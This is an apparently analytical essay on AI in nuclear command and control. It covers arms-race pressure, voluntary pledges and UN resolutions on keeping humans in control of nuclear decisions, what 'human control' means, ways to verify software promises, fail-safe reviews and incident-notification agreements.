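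The strongest pressure to adopt AI comes from the belief that whoever leads in it will dominate. Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Singer described a fear of never catching up, which in the ten-year calculation amounts to believing that the lead lasts all ten years. Adopting alone is then worth 50 and mutual restraint 40, so restraint looks irrational. AI software is also hard to observe, so a government may not learn in time that its rival has broken an agreement.

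The belief that governments cannot refuse a technology their rivals may adopt is more plausible for AI in general than for AI in nuclear command. Better AI brings gains in industry, science and conventional war, and no government is likely to give these up because of a nuclear risk. Automated launch offers a small and uncertain gain and creates a new danger. A country can therefore compete hard in AI while keeping it out of launch decisions. Uses that fall in between, such as tracking mobile launchers, are more difficult because conventional war requires the same sensors, as Lieber and Press pointed out.

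### How to tell whether restraint is still a free choice

A country may lack a weapon because it does not want it or cannot build it, so the absence alone is weak evidence of a free choice. The evidence is stronger if the country could adopt the weapon, believes that a rival has it or soon will, and still refuses.

American land-based missiles will provide one such test. The Minuteman III can carry more than one warhead, and no treaty now limits how many the United States deploys. If Washington keeps these missiles at one warhead each while China's arsenal grows, it will show that a government can hold back under pressure without an agreement. Adding warheads would be harder to interpret, because officials could have had no alternative given the rivalry, or they could have preferred this to other measures, such as keeping more submarines at sea. Records of the options they considered would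 help distinguish the two.

Automated launch could provide an even clearer test of whether governments can refuse a technology that a rival has adopted. If Russia credibly announced that it had removed people from its Perimeter launch system, and the United States, Britain and France protected their own forces and communications instead of copying it, they would have shown that they could refuse.

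Researchers could study the same question without waiting for a crisis by asking officials to decide whether to adopt a new system. They could randomly vary whether a rival already had it, how secure the officials' own second-strike forces were, and how soon they would discover that a rival had cheated. Neither the British surveys nor the wargames asked anyone to make this decision before a crisis. If secure forces or quick detection led most officials to refuse, governments could protect their freedom to choose by investing in both. If most officials adopted the system under every condition, the political-choice view would be much harder to defend.

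## Whether rules for responsible military use change what states do

Governments can also restrain each other by agreement. People who think political choices decide nuclear risk usually call for a responsible-use framework, a set of principles or rules for how armed forces develop and use AI. States have written several since 2022. Nearly all are voluntary, and they differ in how much of the process from sensor detection to weapon launch they cover.

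### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that precede a decision. Horowitz notes that the American Nuclear Posture Review of the same year made a similar pledge to keep a "human in the loop".

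The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general. Endorsing states agree to test systems throughout their working life, to train staff in the limits of the software, including the danger of automation bias, and to have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. They also agree to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, in February, repeated the nuclear promise of 2022, but the final text in November left it out. According to Horowitz, sixty countries have endorsed the declaration. They include the United States, Britain and France, but not China or Russia.

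The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that repeated, almost word for word, the earlier promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. About sixty countries endorsed it, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed the final document, and that neither the United States nor China signed. *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of an expert body set up by the Dutch government, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, advised states to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, but its advice is not binding.

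On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. They signed no joint agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

A month later Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on orders and the principle that a person must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Although the section is part of a law, it is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system or set a penalty.

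The table compares the texts that mention nuclear weapons with a resolution that the UN General Assembly passed in December 2025.

| Text | What must stay under human control | Nuclear-armed states that accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | United States, Britain, France | Political promise |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | The same | Several, including the United States, Britain and France | Political promise |
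| Biden-Xi understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China | Political promise |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | United States | Statement of policy in law |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole | None voted for it | Recommendation |

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution

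The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use on their own, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they put this into practice. An Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding, even though it uses the word "demands".

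The United Nations adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea opposed it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) call these votes unsurprising, but think the resolution has created a place where countries can keep discussing the human role.

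The resolution's sponsors and its language on disarmament may partly explain why some states did not vote for it. According to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a record of the draft, the first sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. All six have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could agree with what the resolution says about AI and still refuse to vote for it because of that statement.

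The scope of the Assembly's request is another obstacle. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control over actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, and each of them can decide which actions are critical. The Assembly asked for human control over whole systems, and the American system has more than 250 components.

Governments gave clearer reasons for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5. In 2024 the United States had voted for a similar text that only North Korea and Russia opposed in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 it voted against the resolution, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global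 governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

Russia objected for different reasons. Its delegate called "responsible use" an exclusively Western concept with criteria that international humanitarian law does not contain, according to UN Transcripts' machine-made transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). He also said the text exaggerated the dangers, arguing that AI in weapons could make errors and miscalculation less likely. Belarus complained that the text did not define its key terms, and Iran called the idea of responsible application ambiguous and restrictive.

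### Diplomacy in 2026

The companion resolution led to the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and international security, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an "informal exchange" among governments and non-governmental organisations. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had proposed the meeting, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that they assumed no fixed end point. Russia had predicted that participants would repeat well-known positions at such a meeting.

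Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, so its members agreed no common text on AI. The two previous conferences had also ended without one. The 2026 conference had been the most obvious place for the treaty's five nuclear powers to widen the 2022 promise.

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the United States again rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). But China had abstained on the nuclear resolution, even though that text quotes the country's own understanding with Biden. Russia won a UN committee vote for its own AI resolution in November, by 79 to 57, but the text expressly excludes military use.

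The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, agreed to limited cooperation outside the UN. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a series of talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

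The Trump administration has not withdrawn from the 2023 declaration, but Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the declaration "appears to be receiving little attention". That seems fair, since the administration stayed out of the Spanish document and opposes global rules, though this opposition does not mean it wants machines to control nuclear weapons.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with little or no human involvement, show how hard it is to agree on binding rules even outside the nuclear field. Around 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. A week-long conference in November 2026 ended with a promise to spend two more years discussing possible new rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

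### What "human control" can mean

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China had done so by 2024. India endorsed this principle in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan has come close, warning at the UN that AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and catastrophe.

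States can agree on the principle of human control because it leaves most of the practical questions open. Nazir and Imtiaz write that states have no common definition of human control and no agreed way to put it into practice. The two writers imagine an official who receives an AI assessment that a launch is 94 per cent probable, from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. An officer with one minute to confirm this assessment might do so and pass it to a president, who then orders retaliation.

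The Biden-Xi understanding would be satisfied, because a person decided to use nuclear weapons. It is debatable whether the 2022 promise was kept, because the officer was involved in informing the president but may have had no real control over what the president heard. The General Assembly's wording would also have required somebody to oversee the software itself, for example by testing it and keeping the power to disconnect it.

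Under a stricter definition, the officer would have control only if he or she could have rejected the assessment for a good reason. That would require other information to compare it with, enough time to do so and permission to disagree. On this definition, a crew with raw radar data and ten minutes has more control than a crew with a better program and one minute, even though both have a person in the same role.

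Uncrewed weapons can also make it unclear whether a human decided to attack. Russia says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, though experts dispute how far the programme has got. Horowitz describes the idea that such a vehicle could wait near an enemy's coast for years. If a leader orders it to sea in peacetime and it later attacks when certain conditions are met, Russia could say that a human made the decision. Critics could reply that the leader decided long before anyone knew the circumstances of the attack. The same argument applies to Perimeter, the partly automatic Soviet launch system, because a person had to switch it on.

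Governments have reasons to keep the phrase vague, since a precise definition would reveal how their command systems work and might rule out software they already use or want. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, which is compatible with a promise that covers only the launch decision. A promise covering everything that informs the decision would require him to say which streams matter and how people check them.

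### Whether leaders promise only what they would do anyway

Singer dismissed the Biden-Xi pledge as easy because neither leader would have considered giving a machine the final decision. The history of the B-21, a new American bomber, supports him. Horowitz quotes the general who led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles in 2016, who planned for the aircraft to carry a crew because he liked having "the man in the loop". The 2022 statement therefore described a preference that the air force already had six years earlier.

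Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options. If he is right, most governments would keep people in charge even without a declaration. The exception would be a government that doubts its forces could survive a first strike, and a voluntary promise is least likely to restrain such a government.

A pledge can still be useful if it changes what others believe. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will keep people in charge of every launch. It expects 95 per cent of governments with that intention to sign a pledge, and 80 per cent of those without it, since signing costs them little. Once the rival signs, Bayes' rule gives

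0.6 × 0.95 ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.64

The pledge has raised American confidence by only four percentage points, leaving it short of the two thirds needed for mutual restraint in the previous section's simplest example.

Suppose that, instead of signing, the rival invites American officers to watch its crews at work. Half of the governments that mean to keep people in charge would accept the loss of secrecy, but only 10 per cent of the others would risk it. Confidence that the rival means to keep people in charge rises to 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 88 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether an act requires a sacrifice, since rivals learn almost nothing from an act that every government would take whatever its plans.

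Promises can also affect people inside a government. An officer who thinks a new program takes too much control from the crew can cite official policy, and a member of Congress can ask how the program complies with Section 1638. Future leaders may value their personal control less than present ones do, but they would have to change a published rule openly. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has documented an official stopping a nuclear AI project on these grounds.

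### How to check a promise about software

Software is harder to verify than missiles. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can count the warheads on a missile, but a government could show inspectors one program and install another after they leave. It would also be very unwilling to let a rival inspect its nuclear command software, because the rival might find a way to break in.

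A government could use a cryptographic hash to help show that the program in its command centre is the one foreign observers saw tested, without revealing the code. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different number. The government would record the program's hash at the test and later show that the program in the command centre had the same one. But the observers would need to trust the machine that calculated the hash. They would also learn only that the program was unchanged, and it could still contain a hidden instruction that no test had triggered.

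Inspectors could instead check the staffing and procedures around the software, which wouldn't require reading any code. They could count the people on a shift, see whether two of them must act together, and watch a drill in which a crew has to reject a false warning. A host could stage these arrangements for a visit, so repeated visits at short notice would be more convincing than a single tour. No nuclear-armed state currently offers its rivals anything like this.

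A promise needs more verification when a state could gain more by breaking it. A state would gain little by breaking a promise not to automate nuclear launch, but could gain a real military advantage by breaking a promise not to use AI to find hidden launchers. Voluntary rules are therefore more likely to work for launch authority than for tracking.

### Why a rule about launch is not enough

The most serious weakness of the narrow promise is that AI can influence a leader long before the final order, for instance by creating false confidence in a warning. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative identified this problem.

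The 2022 promise and the Seoul blueprint already cover "informing" a decision, which answers the complaint about wording. But they leave open which sources of information are critical, and the American, British and French governments have not published a list. An image program that an intelligence unit bought for conventional war may not be on any list, even though its output could end up in a nuclear briefing.

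Fewer nuclear powers also seem to accept wider rules. China accepted the narrow wording with the United States but not the wider wording at Seoul, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the even wider UN text. However, the United States, Britain and France accepted wide wording in 2022 and 2024, when it came from allies and had no disarmament programme attached. Governments that want more nuclear powers to join might therefore do better with a short text on AI alone.

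*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, also describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on the resolution, along with rivalry among the nuclear powers. A short text would help more with the divide than with the rivalry.

### Turning the principle into procedures

Recent proposals focus more on putting existing declarations into practice than on adding new ones. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human launch authority from "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". Specialists have proposed several kinds of safeguard, some of which a government could adopt on its own.

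The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state periodically carry out a fail-safe review, a comprehensive and independent check of how well its nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one between 1990 and 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

Williams thinks that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers could once assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. A review that dropped these assumptions might proceed as follows:

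1. List every program that uses AI in nuclear systems or supplies them with information, including commercial software.
2. Trace what each program's output can reach, for instance from an image label to an intelligence report and then to a president's briefing.
3. Feed in false data at the start and see whether anyone catches the error before the end.
4. Switch the program off and see whether the staff can still do the job.
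5. Give somebody the authority to remove a program that fails, and repeat the review when suppliers change the software.

The second step, a review, would directly address the weakness of a rule about launch. It also needs no treaty, and a government can keep the details secret, though its rivals would then learn little. The government could also ignore the findings. Qualified reviewers would be hard to find because, as Williams says, people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

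A government can ban specific uses of AI. In October 2024, the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Unlike a declaration, these rules were binding on agencies, but a later president can change them.

Rules that name specific functions would leave less room for argument. A list could bar AI from confirming that an order is genuine, changing the alert level of nuclear forces, or sending the president a warning that no person has compared with the sensor data. Engineers can check a design against this list more easily than against the phrase "human control". Software that only recommends a higher alert level would still be a borderline case, especially if officers almost always accepted the recommendation.

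The 2023 declaration already commits its supporters to test military AI throughout its working life. A nuclear standard could go further by requiring developers to test warning software against every known cause of past false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds or a training tape, and to repeat the tests after each update. It could also require them to test the crew and the software together, since accurate software may make a crew less careful. No standard can supply data from a real nuclear attack, so passing would show only that a system avoids known errors.

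Rivals could agree on a standard without exchanging their software, by publishing the list of tests and confirming that their systems had passed. Each government would have to trust the other's confirmation, but it could at least see from the list which mistakes the other had considered.

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of a war neither wants, usually by exchanging information. Horowitz proposes one such measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about military systems that rely on machine learning. It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters at sea between American and Soviet ships and aircraft.

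Suppose an uncrewed American vessel turns towards a Chinese submarine base because its navigation software has failed. Chinese officers suspect an attempt to follow their submarines. Under the agreement, the American navy would quickly report the fault and say how it planned to recover the vessel. China would still have to decide whether to believe the report, but it would have another explanation to consider before it acted.

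Older nuclear agreements show that rivals can accept a duty to notify each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would keep giving this notice. These agreements are useful precedents because each side can observe whether the other gives notice. But notification procedures need to be maintained. In 1995 Norway's message about its research rocket reached Russia but not the radar crews.

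The AI-incident channel announced in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose. Its value will depend on what the two governments agree to report and whether an officer can use it within minutes or has to wait for diplomats.

Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", in which software in nuclear command systems would respond to unusual or uncertain data by slowing the process for further checks. A conventional design might instead raise the alarm faster. Suppose a missile would land in 25 minutes, officers need eight minutes to assess the warning, and sending an order takes four. The president then has 13 minutes to decide. If the software detects conflicting data and adds a five-minute check, the president has only eight.

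The check could prevent a disaster if the warning was false. But an enemy that knew about the rule could feed in conflicting data during a real attack to waste those five minutes. A government that planned to launch on warning might not accept that risk, so the rule is easiest to adopt for countries that have already reduced the pressure on their leaders.

Reducing the alert level of nuclear forces would give decision-makers much more time than any software could, but UN votes have done little to bring it about. Since 1998, India has sponsored a resolution called "Reducing nuclear danger" that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. In 2025 it passed by 117 votes to 50, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United States still keeps land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes.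 This record is a reason to doubt that annual votes on AI will change nuclear practice.

### Acts that would show a change

The clearest sign that a framework works would be a government doing something expensive or inconvenient that it would not otherwise have done. The table lists acts that outsiders could observe and shows whether any had become public by December 2026.

| Act | Why it would be good evidence | Public examples |
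|---|---|---|
| Naming functions that AI may not perform | Others can compare the list with what the government buys | Partial: the American rules of October 2024 |
| Changing or cancelling a nuclear AI programme because of a pledge | The government gives up money or capability | None known |
| Publishing the main findings of a fail-safe review that covers AI | The government admits weaknesses | None known |
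| Reporting an AI fault to a rival | Admitting a fault is embarrassing | None known |
| Giving leaders more time, for instance by ending launch on warning | The change affects war plans and forces | None known |
| Keeping a promise after a rival has openly broken it | Restraint no longer depends on the rival | No such case yet |

The American rules of October 2024 are the best example so far, but they largely repeat what the United States had promised in 2022 and what its officers already preferred. Section 1638 of the defence act is weak evidence for a similar reason. Congress had been working on the act for months before Biden met Xi, so the two leaders' understanding cannot have been the main reason for the section.

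India abstained on the UN resolution in December 2025, but in 2026 it publicly affirmed the resolution's central principle in a statement at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same conviction in the resolution and the statement. The UN debate may have encouraged India to state its position. But India has not said how it will put the principle into practice, and there is no sign that its nuclear forces have changed anything.

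The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed its successor a year later. It also helped start the summits but did not endorse the Spanish document. These reversals show that diplomatic support can disappear quickly after an election, but not that American nuclear practice became more dangerous, since no public record suggests that the United States relaxed its human-control policy at the same time. Diplomatic support and nuclear practice seem only loosely connected, so a vote for or against a resolution is poor evidence of what a state does in practice.

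Most of these instruments are less than four years old, and armed forces take longer than that to design and buy a command system. The public would also probably not know if a planner had dropped a dangerous idea because of the 2022 promise, since nuclear planning is secret.

Researchers could learn more from conventional military AI, where more countries are involved and less is secret. They could compare the sixty or so countries that endorsed the 2023 declaration with those that did not. Suppose that 20 per cent of each group had published rules for testing military AI by 2022, and that by 2028 the shares were 60 per cent of the endorsers and 50 per cent of the others. The endorsers' share would have risen by 40 percentage points, but the others' would have risen by 30 without endorsement, so at most about 10 points could be the declaration's effect. The effect might be smaller still,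 because countries that were already planning such rules had more reason to endorse the declaration.

The same comparison would not work for the nine nuclear-armed states, because they are too few and too different from one another. The best evidence would be the history of particular decisions, showing what officials planned before a promise, what they did afterwards, and whether anyone mentioned the promise during the discussions. Historians learned from documents released decades later how American leaders argued over warhead locks in the 1960s, and they may have to wait as long to learn whether these promises influenced decisions.
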